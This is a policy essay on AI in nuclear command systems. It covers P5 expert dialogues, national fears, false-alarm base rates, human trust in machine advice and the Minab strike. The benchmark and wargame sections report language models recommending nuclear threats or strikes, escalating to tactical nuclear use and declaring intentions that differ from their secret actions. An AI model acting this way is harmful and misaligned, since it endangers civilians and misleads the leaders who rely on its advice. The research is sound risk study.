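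Participants in UNIDIR's 2023 retreat in Montreux, Switzerland, shared their fears more fully but barely discussed AI. Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024), in *Nuclear Risks*, report that 14 senior non-governmental experts from the P5 took part, including former officials. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Over two days they discussed what counts as a nuclear risk, using four categories: use that follows a state's doctrine, escalation in a crisis, unauthorised use and accidents. Each country's experts then described how their state sees the risks, and the group finished by discussing what each state could offer the others and where their concerns overlapped.

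The Chinese, Russian and American experts were mainly concerned with specific actions by other states that threatened their own security, while the British and French worried more about the nuclear order as a whole. The discussion also revealed misreadings. Chinese experts had believed that the United States had a programme of conventionally armed intercontinental missiles, which never materialised, and that it planned to put nuclear warheads on its hypersonic weapons, which it had not done. One American expert thought that China and Russia most feared a massive American strike on their nuclear forces. The Russian experts had listed such a strike among their main fears, but the Chinese experts had not included it in their four main risks. The group did, however, discuss China's strong suspicion that Washington might want a first-strike capability.

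The Geneva roundtables of the Normandy P5 Initiative dealt directly with AI in NC3. The organisers held four in-person meetings in Caen and Geneva between 2022 and 2024, as well as online conferences and consultations with the P5's disarmament ambassadors. According to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024), the last meeting, in December 2024, included political leaders, military officials, strategic experts and AI specialists from all five countries. The participants discussed how to put the recent Biden–Xi statement on human control into practice.

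The two published accounts of that meeting differ. In the organisers' joint summary, which GCSP released two months later, the experts oppose neural networks in any military system. The Strategic Foresight Group's own note would allow "probabilistic AI", a term that normally includes neural networks, to help detect threats if there is another source to compare it with. The joint summary calls transparency about AI "critical", while the note calls it ideal but difficult, because the verification it would require does not seem practical in the short term. The joint summary says participants expressed conflicting views, which may explain the differences. A government that read only one account could still badly misjudge what the experts had agreed on.

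Official contacts in 2025 and 2026 seem to have dealt with other matters, and press accounts of the summits mention no comparison of fears about nuclear AI. States could compare these fears in the planned US–China dialogue on AI, the three-way talks on nuclear risks, or the P5's experts' track. The P5 had recently added that track to their official process when the Geneva group met, and the group wanted it to take up AI in NC3.

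### What each state fears

A government's fears may differ from those of the experts who speak at such meetings. The table lists them separately and draws mainly on work by Saltini and by Su and colleagues.

| State | Fears in official sources | Fears among experts and legislators |
|---|---|---|
| China | Rivals using AI to strike its strategic forces, or to undermine its sovereignty | American tracking of mobile launchers; faulty or tampered data; less time to decide |
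| Russia | Attacks on its NC3 by any means | A disarming strike; AI-enabled drones that attack nuclear forces or command posts |
| United States | Accidental launch or escalation because of AI's flaws; losing its technological lead | AI-aided sensors that can find its submarines |
| Britain | Adversaries that use AI in unethical or unsafe ways; escalation at machine speed | Losing the ability to retaliate; an adversary's first use in a crisis |
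| France | Cyber and space incidents that could cross the nuclear threshold | Other nuclear-armed states relying too much on AI, or misusing it |
| India | Very little published | Autonomous launch; escalation because of AI in nuclear forces |
| Pakistan | Too little time to judge an incoming missile | Indian missile defences that use AI |

China mainly fears for its retaliatory force. Its experts worry that AI-enabled systems could give a rival an advantage and tempt it to strike first. Saltini reports an official Chinese position that nuclear weapon states should not use such systems against one another's strategic assets. Su and Yuan add that China's 2021 position paper on military AI opposes using AI to undermine China's sovereignty and territorial security, which they think may be a red line. China's official papers also object to "exclusive groups" and to obstructing other countries'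 technological development. A Chinese delegation could well bring up export controls, which an American delegation might regard as a separate subject.

Chinese experts do not all agree on the threats, so the fears a Chinese team brings to an exchange will partly depend on whom Beijing sends. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, describes a continuing debate about how much AI-enabled conventional weapons threaten China's nuclear forces, how well remote sensing works under water, and how vulnerable AI would make the processing of warning data. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies set out several ways in which AI in NC3 could increase the risk of nuclear escalation. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* adds the fear that a cyberattack on a satellite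 ground station could compromise nuclear command.

Saltini writes that France is less concerned about AI itself than about other nuclear-armed states relying on it excessively or using it unethically. This fear is harder to attribute to the French government. French officials say almost nothing about AI in nuclear weapons, partly because they regard the technology as immature and partly because France has a conservative tradition of debate about deterrence. Most of what outsiders know comes from independent experts. A negotiator should therefore ask the French government whether it shares this fear before citing it as French policy.

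British officials have been more direct. The 2022 defence AI strategy predicts that adversaries "will use technology in ways that we would consider unethical and unsafe". A House of Lords committee went further in 2023, acknowledging that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. The committee is part of the legislature, so its report is not government policy.

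Russian experts at the Montreux retreat feared a disarming strike that combined nuclear and conventional weapons, but they did not attribute this threat to AI. Shakirov's survey, published in November 2023, did find Russian authors who feared that AI-enabled drones could target nuclear forces or command posts. Ukraine's AI-guided drones later damaged Russian early-warning radars and bombers, so Western governments that dismissed the fear as propaganda would have missed a real danger.

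In papers for NPT meetings that Su and colleagues cite, states without nuclear weapons worry about "error and fast-tracked escalation", and about design flaws and biased data that lead someone to misread a situation. These states would suffer from a nuclear war too, so their fears are worth collecting even if the nuclear-armed states first talk among themselves.

### Where the fears mirror each other

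Several countries fear that AI will help a rival find the forces they would need to retaliate. Chinese experts worry about mobile launchers, and an American nuclear weapons laboratory worries about submarines. The Lords committee's warning is especially relevant to Britain, which relies entirely on submarines for its deterrent. Each country may see its own tracking of a rival's forces as ordinary intelligence work and the rival's tracking as preparation for a first strike.

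The fear of bad data is different because a state can suffer from its own mistake as well as its rival's. If Chinese or American officers trusted a false warning, both countries could be destroyed. All of the P5 recognise this risk, and no state has to accuse another of bad intentions to discuss it.

All of them also fear falling behind, but this fear encourages them to adopt AI sooner. Saltini warns that it could lead states to adopt systems before anyone has shown them to be reliable. An exchange might help if it showed that a supposed lead did not exist, but it could do harm if it convinced one side that the other was further ahead than it had thought.

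Two states can fear the same kind of attack from each other without realizing it. The American experts in Montreux worried less about an all-out attack than about a limited nuclear strike by an adversary trying to end a conflict. Baklitskiy and Opatowski also record the suggestion that Washington does not appreciate China's concern about a limited American first strike.

### Why a shared fear can support an agreement

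Shared values would be a weak basis for an agreement on nuclear AI. Britain says it will use military AI to uphold democratic values, and contrasts this with states that use AI to control their populations. China objects to hegemony and to technological blocs. Ethics features much less in Russian writing on military AI than in Western writing. An agreement that endorsed one of these outlooks would require the other governments to concede an argument about their own conduct. They could accept an agreement based on a shared danger simply to protect themselves.

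Suppose two states could both adopt some AI system. Let *b* be the benefit to a state of having the system, *r* the danger its own system poses to it, and *c* the danger its rival's system poses to it. If neither state adopts the system, each gets zero. If both do, each gets *b* − *r* − *c*. Both are therefore better off without the system when *r* + *c* is greater than *b*.

Whether the states keep an agreement to forgo the system depends on *r* alone. If *r* is greater than *b*, a state would not want the system even if its rival had one, so it has no reason to cheat. For most states, this is probably true of software that launches missiles by itself. If *b* is greater than *r* but less than *r* + *c*, both states prefer a world without the system, but each would gain by secretly building one. A system for tracking missile submarines may be an example, and a promise not to build one would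 need some means of verification. If *b* is greater than *r* + *c*, the states would rather both have the system, so they have no reason to agree to forgo it.

Nobody can put reliable numbers on these quantities, and they may differ between the two states. But each government can estimate its own *b*, *r* and *c* far better than its rival's. When the two governments tell each other what they fear, each gets some evidence about the other's *r* and *c*.

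Adversaries have cooperated on this basis before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea because both wanted to avoid dangerous encounters between their warships and aircraft. Baklitskiy and Opatowski mention a smaller case. When wildfires approached the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Arzamas, American and Russian specialists had useful discussions about protecting nuclear sites from fire, without needing a common view of the world.

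Fear can also push states away from agreement. A shared fear supports an agreement only if the states fear something that they can both give up. One Chinese expert in Montreux thought that China should enlarge its arsenal until its threat was convincing, and an American expert replied in effect that talks with Russia would be difficult while China's forces seemed unconstrained. Both sides were afraid and were planning for the worst case.

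### How to run an exchange

The organisers first have to choose a track: track 1 is for officials, track 1.5 for officials and outside experts together, and track 2 for outside experts only. Officials know more and can commit their governments, but they can rarely speculate openly. Saltini proposes that officials discuss human control and the danger of over-reliance on automation while a track 2 group deals with technical subjects, such as how to ensure human oversight in practice. For China and the United States, starting with track 1.5 may be better. Officials could listen and correct obvious errors without presenting a national position, and the experts could keep meeting if the governments suspended formal talks.

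Each team should include someone who has worked in nuclear command or warning, an AI engineer and a diplomat. Shakirov's survey found that Russian military authors concentrate on technical problems and international relations scholars on diplomatic ones, and that the two communities only occasionally overlap. A team drawn from just one of them would leave out the other's fears. Shakirov also wanted people who work with AI to take part in the talks.

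Chinese scholars disagree about how broadly to define strategic stability, and this affects the agenda for talks. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes one school that sees nuclear weapons as only one factor in stable relations, and another that defines stability narrowly, as low incentives to launch a nuclear attack or build up arms. The first school has wide influence among foreign policy practitioners, and agendas for nuclear dialogues with Chinese experts often include general topics. An American organiser who insisted on discussing only software might lose the Chinese participants' interest, so a short opening session on the wider relationship would be a reasonable concession.

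The teams should then agree on working definitions of AI, NC3 and human control, even if these apply only during the meeting. They should also agree on which topics are off limits, such as the location of forces or the weak points of a particular network. The title of the meeting can matter as well. Participants in Montreux suggested that Russia and China might be more interested in "deeper predictability" than in "transparency", and that "prevention of nuclear war" might win broader support than "nuclear risk reduction".

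Before they meet, each team writes down what it fears in the other's AI. A useful entry names the system, the situation in which it would be dangerous, how the team's own state would respond, and the evidence for the fear. A hypothetical Chinese entry might read: "In a crisis over Taiwan, American software could follow our mobile launchers from satellite images. We would disperse more of them and raise their alert level. We infer this capability from published research." Describing the response is particularly useful because it shows the other side what the fear could lead to. Each entry should also state whether it is the government's position or the team's own judgement.

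Each team should also write down what it thinks the other side fears. This takes little time and tests how well the two sides understand each other. In Montreux, an American guess about China's biggest fear did not match the risks the Chinese experts had listed. Writing down guesses in advance would make such mismatches easier to see.

A neutral organiser, such as UNIDIR, collects the papers and puts the entries side by side. The teams then go through them one at a time. For the Taiwan entry, the American team would ask what evidence had convinced the Chinese before responding. The American team might say that the capability does not exist, that it exists but has another purpose, or that the team cannot comment. The organiser should record refusals to comment too, without treating them as admissions.

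Next, the teams play out a scenario, because some fears emerge only when people have to act. Suppose that during a naval standoff, a failure hits a Chinese satellite ground station that serves both the armed forces and commercial internet traffic. The Chinese team has to decide whether an AI-driven cyberattack has begun and whether a strike on China's nuclear forces will follow. The American team knows that US hackers entered the station's network, but only to spy. The teams then swap countries and play again, so that the Americans have to interpret the failure as China. The organiser notes each time one team misunderstands what the other is doing.

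The teams then return to their lists and mark each fear as shared, one-sided, mistaken or unresolved. They should call a fear mistaken only if the team that holds it agrees. A Chinese expert will not stop worrying about American hypersonic weapons just because an American says they carry no nuclear warheads. Baklitskiy and Opatowski note that even if Washington did change its nuclear doctrine, it would have a hard time convincing China. If the evidence is secret or missing, the teams mark the fear as unresolved.

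Finally, the teams report to their governments. Both governments should receive the same text, in both languages, recording each participant's approval or objection. APLN suggests that Chinese and American experts work together to send a message to Beijing and Washington, and a marked list of fears would give them something specific to send. Each government can then say privately which fears it recognises as its own. One meeting is not enough, because the technology and the fears will change. Shakirov recommends regular exchanges for the P5.

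### How exchanges fail

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. The P5 do not disclose which algorithms they intend to use in NC3, so a rival cannot easily tell whether its fears are justified. Secrecy hinders an exchange of fears less than an exchange of data, because a state can describe what it fears without describing its own systems. The state that hears the fear may have to reveal something to dispel it, but it can often answer with a rule, such as when an officer must check a warning, instead of a technical detail.

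Participants may also recite official positions. The British experts in Montreux said that in their own country a stated policy tends to become its own justification, and the same may be true in other bureaucracies. Baklitskiy and Opatowski write that one side often believes the nuclear risk would disappear if the other changed its behaviour. Organisers can reduce both problems by requiring each team to include at least one fear about its own systems. Such a fear is difficult to recite from an official speech, and sharing it gives the other team a reason to be candid.

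A state can reveal a weakness by saying what it fears. If China said exactly which sensors could find its launchers, it would be telling the United States where to invest. The American team would have the same problem with submarines. Both should describe what they fear at the level of functions, such as "tracking mobile launchers", and leave out the method. A state may also exaggerate a fear to make its rival give up a useful system. The other team can ask what the state has done about the danger. A state that has spent nothing on protecting its launchers may not be very afraid for them.

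Experts without access to classified information are a more serious problem, because they may sincerely describe fears that their government does not have. They work mainly from published sources, which are limited. SIPRI (2026), a survey of AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States, relied partly on technical, media and industry reports because the official record was unclear. Experts also read one another's work. If Chinese analysts take a fear from a Western journal and Western analysts then cite it as Chinese thinking, an American delegation may hear its own worries repeated. Former officials can help, though their knowledge becomes outdated. Briefings before the meeting and a government response afterwards are better safeguards.

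Easing one state's fear can increase another's. Pakistan fears that it will not have time to recognise an Indian nuclear strike, and faster warning software might help. India could reasonably fear that the same software would mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one. If Pakistan slows the software down so that officers can check its warnings, India's fear decreases and Pakistan's grows. Allies can face the same problem. In Montreux, one proposal was that the United States discuss China's no-first-use policy in terms of "sole purpose", the idea that nuclear weapons serve only to deter or answer nuclear attacks. A French expert objected that this term would harm French strategy and might increase nuclear risks.

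No wording will reconcile such fears, but the parties can sometimes change the circumstances behind them. India and Pakistan, for example, could agree not to fire missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads near each other's command centres, which would give Pakistan less reason to hurry. If the parties cannot agree on such a step, they should record the disagreement and leave the subject out of the assurance. A vague sentence that each side could interpret as addressing its own fear would only give them something else to argue about in a crisis.

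## Checking the fears against tests and real events

When two governments compare their fears, there will probably be several that neither can confirm or dispel by talking, but outside evidence can help with some of them. Governments do not publish tests of AI inside working nuclear command systems, so the evidence comes from old false alarms, simulated crises played out by language models and people, and AI-assisted targeting in a conventional war. It mainly concerns two fears that all of the P5 share: that false data could start a war, and that operators could trust a machine too much. It does little to settle whether AI will be able to find submarines or mobile launchers.

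### False alarms and the value of a second sensor

On the night of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites from a bunker south of Moscow. Relations with the United States were very tense after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The computers reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars could not yet have detected real missiles, so they could neither confirm nor rule out an attack. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false warning. Petrov did not control any missiles, and nobody knows what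 Soviet leaders would have done if he had endorsed the warning.

Petrov was in effect taking account of a base rate, which is how common something is before any new evidence arrives. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,099 alarms would be real, so a single alarm means that the chance of an attack is about 1%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer:

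(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098

A second sensor that is just as good and fails independently of the first would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but repeat only one of the 10,000 false ones. Both sensors would give an alarm on 99 days, and there would be a real attack on 98 of them, so the chance of an attack when both give an alarm rises to about 99%. The American two-sensor check is based on this logic.

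The gain depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. If a single AI model interprets the data from both the satellite and the radar, it can make the same mistake with each. The table shows how quickly the second alarm loses its value when errors are shared.

| How often the second sensor repeats a false alarm from the first | Chance of an attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 (independent) | 99% |
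| Once in 100 | About 50% |
| Once in 10 | 9% |
| Every time | 1% |

Even a rare shared error can make a leader far too confident that an attack is under way. If the model causes just one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms and repeats those on the second sensor, an attack that a leader believes is 99% certain is only 50% likely. Petrov's five missiles were an extreme case, because one satellite system had misread the same sunlight five times, producing what looked like five pieces of evidence.

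American officers faced a similar problem in November 1979, when data from a training exercise entered live warning computers. Screens at several command centres showed a large Soviet attack, and they matched because the same computers supplied them. Officers checked directly with the radar sites and the satellite data, found no launches, and ended the alert within minutes. If one AI model had been their only source of interpreted data, they would have needed a way to check the underlying data without it.

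The example assumes a base rate, but nobody knows the true rate, and it rises in a crisis. If the chance of an attack that day were one in 1,000, a single alarm from the same sensor would mean a 91% chance of an attack. How leaders interpret an alarm therefore depends heavily on what they already believe about their rival. A government that overestimates the other side's hostility will take a false alarm more seriously than it should, however good its sensors are. This is a practical reason to correct mistaken fears in peacetime.

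### What language models recommend in a crisis

States also worry that AI advisers will push leaders towards escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese language models on 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. In the half that concerned escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and had to choose one of five options: no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers put different states in the same situation, added sentences that raised the pressure, shuffled the order of the options and asked every question five times. They collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

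Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8% of answers for ERNIE, the lowest share, and 23% for GLM, the highest. Both models are Chinese, so country of origin doesn't explain the difference between them.

The advice was also unstable. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of cases. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. A staff officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and recommended nuclear use most often.

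The models' choices depended more on which state they were advising than on the sentences added to increase the pressure. On average, models chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The added sentences, which described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike, raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling the differences between states a bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But a Pakistani officer and an American officer could describe the same crisis to the same model and get different advice.

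Multiple-choice questions are a simplified test. The models could not ask for more information or suggest private talks, and when the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. There were no human answers for comparison. All the questions were in English, and the results may not hold for a model that works in Chinese or Russian. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

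Models were much more aggressive when they played a crisis through to the end. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides declared what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could be different. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64% and 86% of its games. The study's figure of 95% is for games in which both sides at least made nuclear signals, such as alerts. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

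GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the difference. Even so, a real missile warning always comes with a deadline, and a government that tested a model only without deadlines could badly misjudge it.

Payne also simulated accidents. The program occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive action. That side knew the action was unintentional, but its opponent could see only the action itself, much as a real government would struggle to tell whether a rival's action was deliberate or a malfunction. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two by intensifying GPT-5.2's already extreme moves.

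The gap between Jensen's 2% and Payne's 64% or more exists partly because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would do so in about a quarter of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setup. Payne's models were rival leaders in a contest that one side would win, whereas Jensen's gave advice on a single decision. Payne's instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so some of the aggression was part of the role. The games are therefore a poor guide to how often a real adviser would recommend a strike. They are better evidence that a series of choices can produce an outcome that a single answer would not suggest.

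Similar warnings go back to a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes. They used five earlier models to simulate 14-day crises among eight invented countries, with 27 possible actions. All the models tended to escalate suddenly, in some cases to nuclear use, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive. The models in both studies are now obsolete, and developers have already released successors to the ones that Jensen and Payne tested. The exact rates will keep changing, but every round of tests so far has found unpredictable behaviour.

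The problem also occurs outside nuclear questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the task. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Specialised warning software may also be much better at its one task than a general-purpose model. But the results show why a buyer should not accept an average score as proof of reliability, especially for a system that interprets images.

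### How people treat a machine's advice

A recommendation does harm only if someone acts on it. Automation bias makes people more likely to act on it, but they can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a correct output because it came from a machine. Exercises with human players have produced both mistakes.

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran for the US State Department. Participants played national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. Over several rounds, they considered using AI to merge data streams, support decisions and help select targets, and they had to deal with attacks on the decision-support system. They trusted human sources more than machines. Some pointed out that leaders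 learn how far to doubt a human source but have no comparable experience with algorithms. Others replied that people may overestimate human intelligence too.

The players were still willing to leave many of the AI systems on during the crisis to measure how well they worked, although some would not have acted on the results. A crisis is a bad time for such a trial because nobody can check most of the outputs until it is over. Players also feared that an attacker could corrupt the data, and that leaders might then misjudge when to trust the system.

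Wehsener and colleagues do not quantify the difference in trust, and recommend further study of its size. They also think the results would probably have been very different without the AI researchers, who knew which questions to ask. The policy specialists distrusted systems that were hard to understand, but could not tell which of those systems were technically realistic. A real group of ministers and generals might not include any AI researchers.

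At a more recent European Leadership Network workshop, described in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), groups played the same simulated crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added deepfakes, cyber disruption and AI-generated misinformation, and the third also added AI-based warnings about points where bias might enter the discussion. Some participants trusted the model's predictions too much. Others objected that they did not know what it was "optimising for".

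Participants tended to accept outputs that fitted their expectations and set aside those that did not. One said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." Participants also worried that a confident forecast of a low risk of war could encourage leaders to take chances they would otherwise avoid.

This selective trust undermines the main argument for human control, that a person provides a second check on the machine. Like the second sensor in the base-rate example, that check can greatly increase a warning's value if the officer compares the warning with separate evidence. An officer who approves a warning because it looks plausible adds almost nothing. The officer may not notice the difference, because agreeing with output that rests on the officer's own assumptions feels much like verifying it.

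None of these exercises measured how common either mistake is. Pogrebna and Paul relied largely on participants' accounts of their own behaviour, and every group played the rounds in the same order, so practice may explain some of the changes between rounds. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran eight exercises on new surveillance technology with nearly 150 people. The organisers acknowledge in *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* that they did not design the exercises to produce replicable data. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent how wargames can map AI nuclear dangers* recommends more experimental wargames for this reason. A simple one would give half the groups a correct machine warning and the other half a false one, then count how many groups in each half accepted it.

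### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so most of what is known about AI's role comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

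The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the rest of the site, and later satellite images showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An American analyst noted some of the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

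American planners were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps select targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. Some staff at US Central Command had expected the software to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left planners less time to finalise targets, and that the government had cut the number of staff working to protect civilians. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

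People disagree about how much AI was to blame. Officials familiar with the inquiry listed overreliance on AI among several causes. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack by itself.

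These accounts are largely compatible. A person can make the final decision based on a machine's recommendation that is wrong because someone failed to update a database years earlier. It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Washington blamed outdated maps and databases. China has never accepted that explanation, but if it is true, planners can make this kind of mistake without AI. Maven may have added speed, along with the belief that the software was doing a check that nobody had assigned to it.

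Minab is weak evidence about nuclear warning, since planners chose the target for their own attack and were not responding to incoming missiles. But it shows the same gap in a narrow promise as the six-minute case, because a human did make the decision, according to Petraeus. A rule requiring someone to check the database entry against recent images might have helped.

### The case that AI could reduce error and buy time

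Advocates of AI in nuclear command can draw a different lesson from the same cases. The software that misread the sunlight in 1983 did not use machine learning, and a system trained on many examples of reflections might have recognised the reflection. At Minab, the satellite images contained the evidence that people had failed to put in the right database, and software that compared each target with the latest images could have caught the error. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

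In the base-rate example, if AI reduced false alarms from one every 10,000 days to one every 100,000 without missing more attacks, leaders would face a false alarm about once in 270 years instead of once in 27. The chance that a single alarm was real would rise from 1% to about 9%. That is still far too low to justify a launch, but a separate sensor would have fewer errors to catch.

AI could also save time by finishing routine comparisons sooner. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's project thought that any AI in nuclear command should give leaders more time to check for false alarms and deception. One technical expert in the exercise distinguished between software that suggests hypotheses for people to verify and software whose output counts as verification. Using software only to suggest hypotheses is safer because a separate check can catch a wrong one, but that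 check takes up some of the time the software saved.

Leaders could also use AI long before a crisis begins. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that capable AI might contribute most to stability by helping leaders explore how a conflict could unfold. It could show them where escalation tends to get out of control and which military postures leave more room for error. Payne also considers simulation a powerful tool for strategic analysis, provided that researchers calibrate it against how people reason. The instability of the models is less of a problem here because planners can run a scenario hundreds of times and study the range of results, which they could not do with a missile already in flight.

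The argument that AI could improve warning is plausible, and the evidence against language models as crisis advisers does not refute it, because a classifier that separates missile plumes from sunlight is a very different tool from a chatbot that recommends a response. But the published tests do not show that AI has reduced false alarms in a nuclear warning system. A government could find out privately by running the new software on decades of recorded sensor data, including the known false alarms, and comparing its errors with those of the old software. This would measure false alarms quite well. The detection rate would be harder to establish, because the archive contains missile tests and space launches but no nuclear attack.

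## Agreeing on the systems to avoid

Two governments that have checked their fears against outside evidence will still have a long and uneven list of them, and few entries will describe something a state could give up. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which grew out of the Normandy P5 Initiative, says that exchanging fears "can lead to a common understanding on not using the most dangerous systems", but it does not explain how to choose those systems.

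Drafters can start by rewriting each fear as a use of a system. "The United States could disarm us" describes an outcome that would require software to find mobile launchers, accurate missiles to hit them and defences against any that survive. AI matters most for finding the launchers, so drafters should list that use. They can then merge entries that describe the same use. For example, China's worry about its launchers and America's worry about its submarines both become "AI that locates retaliatory forces".

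The two sides drop the fears that both have marked as mistaken. They should keep the unresolved ones, because a state gives up very little by promising not to use a system it doesn't have. If the United States has no software that can release a launch order, it loses nothing by ruling such software out, and China gets a commitment that addresses a fear no briefing could dispel.

### Grading the candidates

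The European Leadership Network's 2023 report offers a way to sort what remains. Saltini rates an AI system on its technology, the area where a state would use it, and its degree of autonomy. The technological part has five measures:

- transparency, or how well people can understand the way a model reaches its output
- generality, or how many kinds of task it can handle
- performance, or how well it does them
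- scalability, or how much it improves with more data and computing power
- reliability, which covers confident false outputs, weakness to cyberattack and behaviour that departs from what its users want.

Saltini includes performance and scalability, though both seem desirable, because larger and more capable models bring new risks and tend to be harder to understand.

Areas of use are graded by impact, which is low for monitoring equipment, moderate for analysing sensor data, high for suggesting courses of action in a crisis, and very high for autonomous retaliation. Autonomy ranges from light automation of one task to full autonomy, with systems that leave crucial decisions to people in between. The table applies these categories to four systems. Its grades for area of use follow Saltini's examples, and the other entries are judgements that two delegations might dispute.

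| System | Technological risk | Area of use | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance scheduler | Low: a narrow task, and engineers can inspect the part | Low | Light |
| Satellite-image classifier | Medium: narrow but opaque, and may detect objects that are not there | Moderate for sorting images, high for spotting launch preparations or targets | Partial |
| Language model that proposes responses | High: general, opaque and prone to confident errors | High | Partial |
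| Automatic retaliation | Low with fixed rules, higher with a learned model | Very high | Full |

The classifier's grade depends on how it is used. The same software could be used to count trucks at a missile base for a monthly report or to warn a commander that the missiles are about to launch, so a list that named only the software would be too strict for the first use or too lax for the second.

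Saltini suggests that others could develop the categories into a scoring system but gives no scores. Simple arithmetic shows how hard it would be to develop one. Suppose technological risk and autonomy each get one to three points and the area of use gets one to four.

| System | Technology | Area | Autonomy | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance scheduler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
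| Classifier that spots launch preparations | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Language model that proposes responses | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Rule-based automatic retaliation | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 12 |

Adding the points gives the language model the same score as a machine that can start a nuclear war. Multiplying them gives the language model a worse score than that machine and the image classifier a score equal to the machine's. A delegation could also choose whichever formula favored its own projects.

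A later version, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025), is more useful for this purpose. It adds redundancy, meaning backups that keep working when the AI fails, and considers systems that feed into NC3 from outside. It still does not quantify the risks, but it proposes the threshold that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. If the maintenance scheduler fails, a missile may be out of service for a week. If the classifier fails, an analyst with another source can catch the mistake. If automatic retaliation fails, the result may be a war, even if its rules are transparent.

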